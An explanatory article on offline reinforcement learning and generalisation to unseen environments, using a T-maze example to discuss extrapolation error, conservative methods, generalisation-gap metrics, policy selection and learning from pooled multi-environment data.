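# Offline reinforcement learning tested on unseen environments, and what mixed datasets from many tasks can and cannot provide

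## Learning from recorded data and acting in environments the data do not contain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from rewards rather than from examples of correct answers. Usually it learns by trial: the agent acts, observes what happens and changes its behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed set of recordings produced by some other person or program, and it adds nothing to them during training. Medicine is a standard motivating example. As Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a partly trained program could not be allowed to treat patients, but the treatment histories of real patients could serve as data.

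However, a policy learned from recorded data may have to treat a new patient, control a robot in a new home or play a new game level, none of which the data contain. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noted that offline learning lacked benchmarks for this kind of test. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, then built one from video games and a simulated shopping site. The difficulty also occurs outside offline learning, and it persists. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence*, describes learned policies as often failing beyond the distribution they were trained on.

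### A decision process small enough to compute by hand

The usual mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of

- a set S of states and a set A of actions;
- a distribution p₀(s) over starting states;
- the dynamics T(s′|s,a), which give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s,a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

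"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The Q-value Q(s,a) of a policy is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

For example, suppose an agent starts in cell A, at the foot of a T-shaped maze. Cell B is above A, and the junction J is above B. A dead end, L, is to the left of J, and the exit, R, is to the right. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall. Entering the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to go up, up, right, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. Under that policy, the Q-value is 1 for going right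 at J, 0.9 for going up at B, and 0.81 for going up at A. Going left at J adds two steps, so its Q-value is also 0.81.

Under the best policy, the Q-value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q-value available in the next state, averaged over possible next states if chance plays a part. Q-learning starts with a guess for every Q-value, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the value this equation gives when the other guesses are plugged in. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping.

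Suppose somebody has recorded four episodes in this maze. In one, the agent went directly to the exit. In the other three, it went left at J, came back from the dead end and then went right. The average return over the four episodes is 0.69.

The simplest way to use the recordings is behaviour cloning (BC), supervised learning that predicts the recorded action from the state and ignores the rewards. The recordings contain seven decisions at J, four to the right and three to the left, so a cloned policy goes right with probability 4/7 and has an expected return of about 0.71. To improve on the recorded behaviour, a learner can use the rewards to estimate Q-values. It can then find that at J going right has a value of 1 and going left only 0.81, always go right, and get a return of 0.81.

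### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed dataset

To do better than the recorded behavior, an agent must sometimes act differently. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions about the results of such actions, and ordinary Q-learning estimates those results poorly.

None of the four episodes includes going down at J. The Q-function is normally a neural network, which returns a number for every state and action, recorded or not. Suppose it returns 5 for going down at J. The true value is 0.81, since the agent would only lose two steps. The update for going up at B uses the highest Q-value at J, which is now 5, and so sets the value of going up at B to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, when the true value is 0.9. The update for going up at A then gives 4.05. The error also reaches the dead end, because going right from L leads back to J. From there it spreads to the recorded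 action of going left at J, whose value becomes 4.05, about four times that of walking out of the exit.

The resulting policy goes up twice, then alternates between down and up forever. Its return is 0, which is lower than the return of every episode in the data.

This happens for two reasons. First, the network's guesses for unrecorded actions may be too high or too low, but taking the maximum selects those that are too high. Second, an offline agent never corrects these guesses, because it has no recordings of those actions to learn from. An agent that could act would try going down at J, receive no reward and lower its estimate. A neural network can make the error worse, because raising the neighbouring values may also raise the wrong guess.

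Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the phenomenon extrapolation error and listed three causes. The data lack some state-action pairs, a finite sample misstates the probabilities of random transitions, and training weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, which may differ greatly from how often the new policy encounters it. The researchers trained an offline agent with a standard algorithm on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The first held a million steps of deliberately noisy, varied behaviour. The second was the growing experience of an agent that was still learning, so the two agents trained on the same data at the same time. The third held a million steps from an expert. In all three cases, the offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that had produced the data. With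 the expert data, its value estimates diverged rapidly and it failed to learn, although copying the expert would have worked. In the Atari experiments of *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), existing algorithms trained on data from a single behaviour policy also performed worse than that policy.

### Four ways round the problem

Four methods recur throughout the literature, and each stops the 5 from doing damage at a different point.

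Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). It trains a generative model to produce actions like the recorded ones, samples a few candidates, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest Q-value. In the maze, the model would generate left or right at J and rarely down.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), which changes the estimated values of actions instead of the set of candidate actions. It adds a term to the training loss that lowers the Q-values of actions the current policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. If that term has enough weight, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, below its true value, which is the technical meaning of pessimism.

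*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns without estimating the values of unrecorded actions. IQL replaces the maximum with an upper expectile, an average that gives extra weight to higher values, taken over recorded actions only. At J, with values of 1 and 0.81, the plain average is 0.92 and the 0.9 expectile is 0.985. The policy is then trained by behaviour cloning that gives more weight to actions with better-than-usual values.

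*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains a sequence model, of the same type as GPT language models, to predict each recorded action from the preceding states and actions and from the rewards still to come in that recording. At test time, the user asks for a high return and the model generates actions to match. This method does not need Q-values, a maximum over them or bootstrapping, but asking for a return that the data never contain would also require the model to extrapolate.

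### A family of environments

None of this yet says what a "new environment" is. The standard tool is the contextual MDP, a family of MDPs with an index, the context, that says which member the agent is in. Kirk and colleagues define it as a tuple

M = (S, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s|c), p(c)).

S, A, R and T are as before. C is the set of contexts, p(c) is the distribution from which the environment draws a context at the start of each episode, and p(s|c) is the distribution of starting states in that context. O is the set of observations, and φ(s,c) determines what the agent observes. The full state is the pair (s,c), so the context can affect the rewards, dynamics, starting state and observations. Unlike the rest of the state, the context cannot change within an episode, so T gives probability zero to any move from (s,c) to (s′,c′) with c′ ≠ c.

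A context may be the random seed of a game level, the weight of a robot's load or the particular patient. If φ passes the context c to the agent, the context is visible. Otherwise the problem is partially observed, even if the agent sees s perfectly.

The experimenter then chooses a training set C_train and a test set C_test from C. The aim is to maximise the expected return over test contexts,

J(π) = E[return of π in context c], with c drawn from p(c) restricted to C_test.

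In the offline version, the agent receives trajectories that a behaviour policy recorded in the training contexts, and never acts in those contexts itself. Mediratta and colleagues, for example, used recordings from 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games with computer-generated levels. They kept 50 further levels for tuning and 100 for testing. In WebShop, the simulated shopping site, a context is a written instruction to buy some product. They split these instructions into 398 for training, 54 for tuning and 500 for testing. The agent does not observe the context as such in either case.

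Because the objective is an average, a policy may score well on it and still do terribly in a few test environments. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this objective with robust reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy that performs best in the worst case.

### Unseen actions, unseen states, unseen environments

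An offline agent can leave its data behind in three ways, and the word "generalisation" does duty for all of them.

Going down at J is a problem because of action shift, which means the learner needs the value of an action that the data do not contain in that state. This causes problems during training. Kumar and colleagues point out that Q-learning on fixed data evaluates unrecorded actions but never unrecorded states, because every state in its updates is recorded.

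State shift appears when the trained policy runs. A policy that acts differently from the recordings reaches different states, and even a close copy makes occasional mistakes. Suppose a cloned policy errs in 1% of the states it trained on and an episode lasts 100 steps. If that error rate held everywhere, the policy would average one mistake per episode. But a single mistake can carry it into a state the recordings lack, where the 1% rate no longer applies and it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. Levine and colleagues give bounds on the expected number of mistakes for error rate ε and H steps. The bound grows as H²ε for a policy cloned from fixed data, but as Hε if the learner can visit new states and ask an expert for the right action there. In this example, ignoring constants, the first bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, and the second is 1.

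Environment shift means that the context itself is missing from the data.

The T-maze shows why this needs separate treatment. It has four cells besides the exit, each with four actions, so sixteen transitions cover everything that can happen. If all sixteen are recorded, there is no action shift or state shift, because the data contain every action in every cell. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning restricted to recorded actions converges to the best policy the data support if the MDP is deterministic and every non-final state that a recorded transition leads to also appears in the data. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The T-maze with all sixteen transitions recorded meets both conditions, and the restriction excludes no actions, so the learner finds the true optimum of 0.81.

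If the exit is moved to the left arm, the policy still goes up, up, right and enters what is now a dead end. The data contain no action for that cell because episodes used to end there, but the agent's next action hardly matters, since the only way out leads back to J, where the policy goes right again. The return is 0, and more episodes from the original maze would not raise it.

Formally, this is also state shift, since the full state is (s,c) and the pair (J, exit on the left) never occurred in the data. It differs from other state shift because more thorough recording in the training environments can fill in missing actions and states, but cannot supply a context that those environments do not have.

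The problem remains even if the agent can see the exit. Suppose the exit is marked with a green square and the agent is given a picture of the whole maze. The rules "turn right at the junction" and "turn towards the green square" prescribe the same action in every recorded state, so they fit the recordings equally well. In the new maze, the first earns 0 and the second 0.81. To choose between them, the learner needs either recordings from a maze with its exit on the left or an assumption, perhaps one built into the network, that favours the rule about the green square.

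Experiments on real benchmarks show the same split, though less clearly. When Mediratta and colleagues recorded data on a single Procgen level and tested on that same level, most offline methods did about as well on most games as the online-trained agent that had supplied the expert data. Chaser, a game full of unpredictable moving enemies, was an exception. This success did not carry over when they trained on 200 levels and tested on others. Every offline method fell behind online learning, and behaviour cloning often beat the methods designed to correct action shift. Environment shift cannot fully explain these results, because the same methods also struggled on the 200 training levels.

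Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) observe in *Generalization in offline RL* that several recent methods reduce pessimism to generalise better to unseen actions, but that nobody had established whether this also improves generalisation to unseen environments.

### What may differ at test time

Kirk and colleagues sort environments by the part of the MDP that the context changes.

| What changes | In the T-maze | In larger problems |
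|---|---|---|
| Appearance (φ) | The walls have another colour | New colours or camera angles in a simulated control task |
| Starting state (p(s\|c)) | The agent starts in L | A car starts out in another city |
| Dynamics (T) | The floor is slippery and some moves fail | Another road surface; a patient who reacts differently to a drug |
| Reward (R) | The exit is on the left | Another shopping instruction; another destination |

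If the reward changes and nothing the agent observes indicates the new goal, no single policy can be right for every goal, so the designer usually has to supply a goal or an instruction. This may partly explain why fewer tests vary the reward. Of the 55 benchmark environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone.

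Some changes fit more than one category in the table. Kirk and colleagues list Procgen as varying in starting state and appearance, whereas Mediratta and colleagues describe their Procgen levels as differing in starting state and dynamics. Both descriptions can be correct, depending on how the state is defined. If the state includes the whole layout of the level, adding a wall changes the starting state but not the rules of movement. If the state is only the agent's position, the same wall changes the dynamics, because it changes where a step to the left leads. Moving the exit of the T-maze is just as ambiguous, since it changes both where the reward is and where the episode ends.

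Test contexts can come from the training distribution or from outside it. In Procgen, the same generator produces training and test levels, much as training and test images usually come from the same source in supervised learning. A robot that learned in simulation and then runs in the real world faces contexts from outside the training distribution. The distinction can be made more precise when the context consists of measurable quantities. For example, a robot's training data might cover loads of 0 to 10 kg on a dry floor, and floors of every wetness from 0 to 10 without a load. A 5 kg load on a dry floor is then interpolation, even if no recording has exactly that weight, while a 20 kg load is extrapolation. A 4 kg load on a floor of wetness 4 falls between the two, because the data include both values separately but not together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation.

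The definition of a contextual MDP does not guarantee generalization in any of these cases. Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to construct families in which training contexts provide no information about test contexts. An agent's success therefore depends on a further assumption about how the environments are related, which researchers often leave unstated.

### Three problems with similar names

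Kirk and colleagues define zero-shot policy transfer as training a policy and then running it in the test environments, with no further training and no prior data from those environments. In the narrower usage, zero-shot RL means that the agent receives a new reward function at test time and must act well on it at once, typically in an environment whose dynamics its data already cover. Wang and colleagues distinguish earlier work on unseen reward functions from their own subject, unseen environments. Other authors use the term more loosely. The abstract of *On Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, for example, applies it to any new task or domain that the agent must handle without practice. In few-shot adaptation, the agent first gets some experience in the test environment, and only its later performance counts.

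Researchers disagree about whether a policy with memory counts as zero-shot or few-shot. Kirk and colleagues let a zero-shot policy use everything it has observed so far in the current episode, so it may identify its environment and adapt before the episode ends. Wang and colleagues look for a single policy that depends only on the current state, and they group policies that depend on history with few-shot methods.

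In the T-maze, what an agent can achieve depends on which definition is used. Suppose the agent sees only its own position, not the exit, and can remember where it has been. It can go right at the junction and, if it meets a dead end, turn round and try the left. It earns 0.81 when the exit is on the right and 0.9⁴ = 0.66 when the exit is on the left. Kirk and colleagues would count this as zero-shot transfer. An agent given one unscored episode to explore first could earn 0.81 in both mazes, but every definition would count that as few-shot adaptation.

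## What a generalisation gap measures

Researchers often summarise a test on unseen environments by the generalisation gap, the average return on the training environments minus the average return on the unseen ones:

gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π).

A policy can have a small generalisation gap because it does badly everywhere, so a small gap alone does not show success. Suppose there are ten training versions of the T-maze, eight with the exit on the right and two with it on the left, and ten test versions, five of each. The agent sees only its own position. The last column of the table gives the optimality gap, which is the best achievable return minus the policy's own. The best return here is 0.81, which an agent that knew where the exit was could earn in every maze.

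| Policy | Training return | Test return | Generalisation gap | Optimality gap in the test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.810 |
| Always go right at the junction | 0.648 | 0.405 | 0.243 | 0.405 |
| Toss a coin at each visit to the junction | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0 | 0.129 |
| Go right, then left if that fails (needs memory) | 0.779 | 0.733 | 0.046 | 0.077 |

The generalisation gap is only informative alongside the test return. A policy that always stands still has a gap of zero without learning anything, while the policy with the highest test return has a larger gap. When Mediratta and colleagues trained on a mixture of expert and weaker play, all their offline methods had similar gaps on average, but behaviour cloning had the highest returns on both the training and the test levels.

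The optimality gap is ambiguous because "best" can mean the best policy for each environment or the best single policy for all of them. To get a return of 0.81 in every test maze, an agent needs either a different policy for each kind of maze or a view of the exit. No single policy that uses only the current position can average more than the coin-tosser's 0.681. The coin-tosser is therefore 16% below the optimum when compared with the best policy for each maze, but at the optimum when compared with other policies that use only position. Some papers use the term differently. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022), the optimality gap measures failures to reach a chosen threshold score, on the assumption that improvements beyond it do not matter.

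### Averaging over games

Returns in different games are on different scales. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, therefore uses min-max normalisation:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_min and R_max are constants for each game that roughly bound the possible returns. In the easy setting, as Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, lists them, these are 3.5 and 10 for the game heist and 2.5 and 64 for starpilot. A raw gap of 1.5 is thus 0.23 on the normalised scale in heist but only 0.02 in starpilot.

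Subtracting one normalised score from another cancels R_min, so a normalised gap doesn't show whether either score is better than chance. A normalised score of zero also differs from a random player's score, although *Impoola* (2025) describes R_min that way. According to Keshari, R_min comes from a policy trained with its observations masked out. Such a policy can still learn useful habits, such as moving mostly in one direction. In the game coinrun, R_min is 5, while a random player earned 3.28 on unseen levels, a normalised score of −0.34.

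Mediratta and colleagues summarise their normalised scores with the interquartile mean. They pool runs across games and random seeds, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest, so that a few extreme results don't distort the average. The Procgen paper uses the ordinary mean, on the grounds that its scores have no outliers.

The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of scores, and the dropped runs may be the interesting ones for generalisation. Suppose a method scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the training levels of four games, and on unseen levels the first score falls to 0.1 while the others stay the same. The interquartile mean falls from 0.75 to 0.65, a gap of 0.10, whereas the ordinary mean falls by 0.20. Both interquartile means exclude the first game because its score is the highest in training and the lowest in testing.

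*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) computes confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the runs, and warns that these intervals understate the uncertainty when there are only three runs.

### Comparing a trained policy with a random one

Keshari's main proposal is to measure a random player's score on the same levels. The study used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard online algorithm, to train agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games. Each game had six runs of 8 million steps, with three random seeds for each of two network designs. Keshari then tested every final policy on the training levels and on 100 held-out levels, with 384 episodes on each set. The random player, which chose uniformly among the 15 actions, played the same levels under the same code.

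These agents learned by playing, not from recordings. The results therefore concern how to read a gap, not how well offline methods generalise.

An evaluator can test a PPO policy by sampling each action from the policy's probabilities or by always taking the most probable action (the greedy rule). Keshari tried both on the same trained weights.

| Game | Random, held-out | Sampled, held-out | Greedy, held-out | Gap when sampled |
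|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

Miner and heist have almost the same generalisation gap, but on unseen levels the sampled miner policy scores five times as much as a random player, while the heist policy's score is indistinguishable from a random player's. The reward in heist is either 0 or 10, so the average rewards imply that the trained policy finished about 29% of the unseen levels and the random player about 32%.

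Even the random player had a gap of 0.39 in heist, where it earned 3.54 on the training levels. This gap is about one standard error, so it may be luck, but a policy that has learned nothing has a gap of exactly zero only if the two sets of levels are equally hard for it. Keshari therefore recommends measuring the random player on both sets.

Keshari also trained heist agents for 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel. Their return on training levels rose to 6.94, but on unseen levels it was 3.00, still no better than random. The gap grew to 3.94 only because the agents played better on training levels. One of the two network designs had a significantly smaller gap than the other, by 1.06, but this is not evidence of better generalisation because both designs were close to chance on unseen levels.

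The choice between sampling and the greedy rule also made a large difference. In miner, the greedy policy did worse than random in all six runs, although sampling from the same weights worked well. The T-maze suggests how this can happen. A policy that goes right at the junction with probability 0.51 does about as well as a coin toss when sampled. Its greedy version always goes right, so it never leaves a maze whose exit is on the left. Keshari considers this kind of repeated failure a plausible explanation but did not isolate it. Another possible explanation is that several of the 15 actions have the same effect, so a favoured move may not be chosen because its probability is split between them. Merging equivalent actions before choosing did not fix the greedy policy in miner or heist, which counts against this explanation.

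Greedy play is sometimes worse than sampling, but it did better in all six fruitbot runs, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

Keshari read the released evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions when evaluating agents that, like PPO's, learn action probabilities directly. In nine of them, the line that runs the evaluation doesn't specify how to choose actions, so a default setting or the training code determines it. Six report a running average of test episodes played during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. Keshari found no project that treated training and test levels differently, and does not claim that any published number is wrong. But readers need to know how actions were chosen to know which policy the gap describes. This also matters offline, because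 behaviour cloning produces action probabilities too, whereas Q-learning is designed to act greedily.

The study covers only one algorithm and half of Procgen's games, and its agents were weak, with an average normalised test score of 0.19 after 8 million steps. Six runs were too few to show whether the sampled bigfish and bossfight policies beat a random player. Beating a random player is also weak evidence of skill. The sampled dodgeball policy did so, but its normalised score was −0.02, slightly below that of a policy trained without seeing the screen.

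### Choosing a model without running it

Every offline method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the strength of the pessimism and when to stop training. In supervised learning, practitioners compare the resulting models by their error on held-out examples. Offline reinforcement learning has no direct equivalent, because the dataset records returns only for the behaviour policy, not for a candidate policy that acts differently.

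Mediratta and colleagues chose hyperparameters by running the trained policies in the games. They trained each setting three times, tested each run for 100 episodes on training levels and 100 on the 50 validation levels, and chose the settings with the best average over all 16 games. For behaviour cloning, they considered four learning rates and four batch sizes. Testing every combination in every game would take 153,600 episodes. They also tested policies on validation levels after each pass through the data and stopped training when the return had not improved for ten passes. Stopping early mattered because many of the methods overfitted within 10 to 20 passes.

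The test levels played no part in these choices, so the test scores are a fair measure of generalisation. However, they do not show what someone with only recordings could achieve. For example, a hospital with the histories of 200 patients cannot choose between candidate policies by trying them on 50 more patients.

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) report in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that most offline RL papers give results for the best settings, found by testing the policy in the environment itself. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) distinguish training one policy and deploying it, which they call zero-shot offline RL, from training several and choosing one after some trial episodes. They find that many papers do the second without reporting it, and with different amounts of tuning, which makes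 their scores hard to compare.

One paper proposes reporting performance as a function of the number of trial episodes. In its tests of ten earlier algorithms on nine datasets, no algorithm was consistently best. More trials sometimes led to choosing a worse policy, because some policies with a poor average return occasionally had a very high return in a single episode, which made them look good.

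The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected. A common method, fitted Q-evaluation, resembles Q-learning but keeps the policy fixed. It updates each value using the action that policy would take next, rather than the highest-valued action. If the policy would go down at J and the dataset doesn't include that action, the estimate still depends on the network's extrapolation.

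In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested offline policy selection on simulated control tasks, with 256 policies per task. When they ranked policies by the values learned during training, the method with no constraint to stay near the data sometimes looked best when it was actually the worst. Re-estimating the values with fitted Q-evaluation reduced the errors, and policies close to the behaviour policy were easier to rank. They concluded that reliable offline selection was achievable.

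Later work gives less reason for optimism. Off-policy evaluation has hyperparameters of its own, which Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call a "chicken-and-egg situation". Liu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, picking the best policy is no easier than estimating the return of each. Suppose a method can always pick the better of two policies. We can then find the value of any policy π by adding a first step that offers a choice between a fixed reward r and continuing with π. If the method picks the reward, π is worth less than r; otherwise it is worth at least r. Repeating this with different rewards narrows the value down to any desired precision. A method that could select policies using few episodes could therefore also evaluate them using few episodes, which is impossible in some problems. The number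 of episodes needed can grow as A^(H−1)/ε², for A actions, H steps and tolerance ε. With four actions and ten steps, A^(H−1) is 262,144.

This is a worst case, and selection is much easier when the data covers all the candidate policies well. But when Liu and colleagues tried to choose among CQL policies using recorded data from two Atari games, no method consistently beat a random choice. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) also found random choice to be a competitive baseline.

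In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) make the most developed attempt to avoid trial episodes altogether. They train several models of the dynamics on the recordings and check that the disagreement among the models is about as large as their error. They then run each candidate policy inside the models and choose the one with the highest median return. The predicted returns correlated strongly with the true ones, and with statistical significance, in 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On four datasets, a tuner that could use the real environment needed between 5,000 and 36,000 additional samples to do as well.

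Fellows and colleagues assume that all the data come from a single MDP, and in their experiments Paine and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also select policies for the environment that supplied the data. A user with recordings from 200 environments could set aside those from 20, train on the rest and estimate how well each candidate policy would do in the 20. The estimates would at least reflect environment shift, but they would still come from off-policy evaluation, with only a tenth of the data, and would probably be least reliable for policies that differ most from the recorded behaviour.

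## Pooling data without environment labels

Some datasets lack labels for which environment each recording came from, so a user can't set aside the recordings from, say, 20 of 200 environments. For example, a shop may have stored what its customers did but not which version of the site they saw, and a collection of gameplay videos may not identify the levels. The learner can still merge all the recordings into one dataset. Wang and colleagues worked out what an ordinary offline method learns from the merged data.

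### The average environment

Suppose that chance picks environment c with probability p(c), and a behaviour policy then records an episode there. Let μ_c(s,a) be the probability that, at a given step, this episode has the agent in state s taking action a. In the merged data, the probability that s′ follows s and a is

T̄(s′|s,a) = Σ_c p(c) μ_c(s,a) T_c(s′|s,a) / Σ_c p(c) μ_c(s,a).

T_c is the dynamics of environment c. The numerator adds up, across environments, how often action a in state s is followed by s′ in the data, and the denominator adds up how often action a occurs in state s. T̄ is therefore a weighted average of the dynamics that gives more weight to environments where the behaviour policy took a in s more often. An environment where the policy never took a in s has no influence on T̄. The same weights apply to the rewards.

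Wang and colleagues call the process with these dynamics and rewards the average MDP. They proved that, given a state and an action, the next state and reward in the merged data have the same distribution as if all the recordings came from this one environment. With enough data, a method that learns a policy based on the current state will therefore find the best policy for the average environment, even though that environment may not exist.

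The proof concerns data used one transition at a time, as in Q-learning. A recording of a whole episode contains more information, because the environment stays the same throughout. If a recording shows a dead end on the right of the T-maze, the exit must be on the left, and a learner with memory could use this.

### One decision, two environments

The weights can be very harmful even in one-step episodes. Suppose environments v and w are equally likely and look the same to the agent, which chooses one of three actions. The recordings come from experts who knew which environment they were in and occasionally made mistakes.

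| | Reward in v | Reward in w | Expert's choices in v | Expert's choices in w | Pooled estimate | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 98% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Action 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1% | 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 98% | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The pooled estimate for action 1 is (0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.99 = 0.99. Nearly all the recordings of action 1 come from v, where it works, so it appears to work almost always. A value learner therefore chooses action 1 or 3 and earns 0.5 on average. The best policy for an agent that cannot tell v from w is to choose action 2, which earns 0.75. An agent that knew its environment would earn 1.

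More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they would only make the estimate of 0.99 more precise. Pessimism would not help either, because the misleading actions are the ones with the most recordings.

Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose doctors choose between two drugs based on an unrecorded test result. In the records, each drug then appears to cure almost everyone who takes it, so there seems to be no reason to prefer a third drug that works fairly well for all patients.

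The trouble comes from the experts' knowledge, not from merging the data. If the behaviour policy had chosen at random in both environments, the weights would be equal, the pooled estimates would be 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5, and the learner would correctly choose action 2. The best policy for the average environment can also be the best one for the real environments, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they call generalisation from unlabelled data impossible for standard methods with memoryless policies.

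They also analysed a standard pessimistic algorithm on merged data. Its error bound has one term that shrinks as recordings accumulate and another that doesn't. The second term is twice the largest difference between a policy's value in the average environment and its true average value. In the example, that difference is 0.49, for action 1. The bound alone doesn't prove that the loss stays above zero, but the example does, because the learner loses 0.25 however much data it has.

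### Does this explain the success of behaviour cloning?

Wang and colleagues suggest that missing environment labels may be why behaviour cloning often beat value-based methods in Mediratta and colleagues' tests. They argue that value learning converges to the best policy for an average environment, whereas cloning converges to the teacher's policy, which doesn't depend on the environment.

But in the example above, the experts' choices do depend on the environment. A clone takes actions 1 and 3 with probability 0.495 each and action 2 with probability 0.01, for an average return of about 0.50, which is no better than value learning.

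The same is true of the example in Wang and colleagues' paper. Its three actions give rewards of 1, 0 and −1 in environment v, and −1, 1 and 1 in environment w. The expert in v usually takes action 1 but takes action 2 a small fraction ε of the time, and the expert in w always takes action 3. The pooled reward estimates are 1, 0 and 1, so value learning chooses action 1 or 3 and earns 0 on average, while action 2 would earn 0.5. Pooling can therefore do harm, but cloning these experts does little better. The clone takes action 2 only ε/2 of the time and earns ε/4 on average, or 0.025 if ε is 10%.

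If one teacher behaves the same way everywhere, the weights cancel in a one-step problem and value learning has no difficulty either, so cloning can gain an advantage in this way only when episodes are longer. Suppose the exit of the T-maze is on the right in half the mazes and on the left in the other half, and the teacher, who sees only its own position, tosses a coin at each visit to the junction. In the merged data, going right leads to the exit half the time and to a dead end half the time, as if somebody moved the exit at random before each attempt. In this average environment, always going right, always going left and tossing a coin all have a value of 0.68 from the start, because each policy can keep trying until it succeeds. Which way the value learner goes therefore depends on chance differences in the data. If it always goes the same way, it earns 0.405 in the real mazes, while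 the clone keeps tossing the coin and earns 0.68.

So missing labels can favour cloning, but only under conditions that the published comparison may not meet. In Procgen the agent sees the screen, and two levels rarely produce identical screens, so merging their data probably causes much less confusion than in these examples.

### Separate estimates, one policy

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the recordings from each environment apart, estimate how well a policy would do in each one, and only then combine the results. The learner needs a label identifying each recording's environment, but the label can be an arbitrary number.

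The first component is pessimistic policy evaluation. For one environment and one candidate policy, the algorithm starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards. At each step it

- estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, using only that environment's recordings;
- subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a), chosen so that with high probability the error of the estimate is no greater than Γ;
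- replaces a negative result by 0, and one above the maximum possible return by that maximum;
- averages over the actions the policy might take.

With high probability, the resulting value is no higher than the true one. Wang and colleagues give a formula for Γ when rewards and dynamics are linear functions of known features. For other problems, they suggest statistical bootstrapping, which means training several models on resampled data and measuring how much they disagree.

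Pessimistic empirical risk minimisation (PERM) then chooses the policy with the highest average over the n training environments:

π_PERM = the policy π that maximises (1/n) Σᵢ V̂ᵢ(π),

where V̂ᵢ(π) is the pessimistic value of π in environment i. The name comes from supervised learning, where empirical risk minimisation means choosing the rule with the smallest average error on the training examples. In PERM, a whole environment plays the part of one example.

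In the one-step case, suppose there are 10,000 recordings from each environment and the penalty for an action with N recordings is 1/√N. In environment v, action 1 has 9,800 recordings and a pessimistic value of 0.99, action 2 has 100 recordings and a value of 0.65, and action 3 has a value of 0. In environment w, actions 1 and 3 swap values. The actions' average values across v and w are 0.495, 0.65 and 0.495, so PERM chooses action 2 and gets a reward of 0.75.

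With 1,000 recordings from each environment, each would have ten recordings of action 2. The action's pessimistic value would fall to 0.43, below the 0.48 of the other two actions, and PERM would earn 0.5. PERM needs about 15 recordings of action 2 in each environment to choose correctly. The improvement from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore comes from the separate estimates, and in this example pessimism only delays it. Wang and colleagues say that pessimism helps generalisation by making each environment's estimates reliable. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that its effect depends more on whether it respects the symmetries of the problem than on how strong it is.

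PERM cannot reach 1 with any amount of labelled data. It uses labels during training, but the policy it produces cannot distinguish v from w. Gaining the remaining 0.25 requires information from the test environment.

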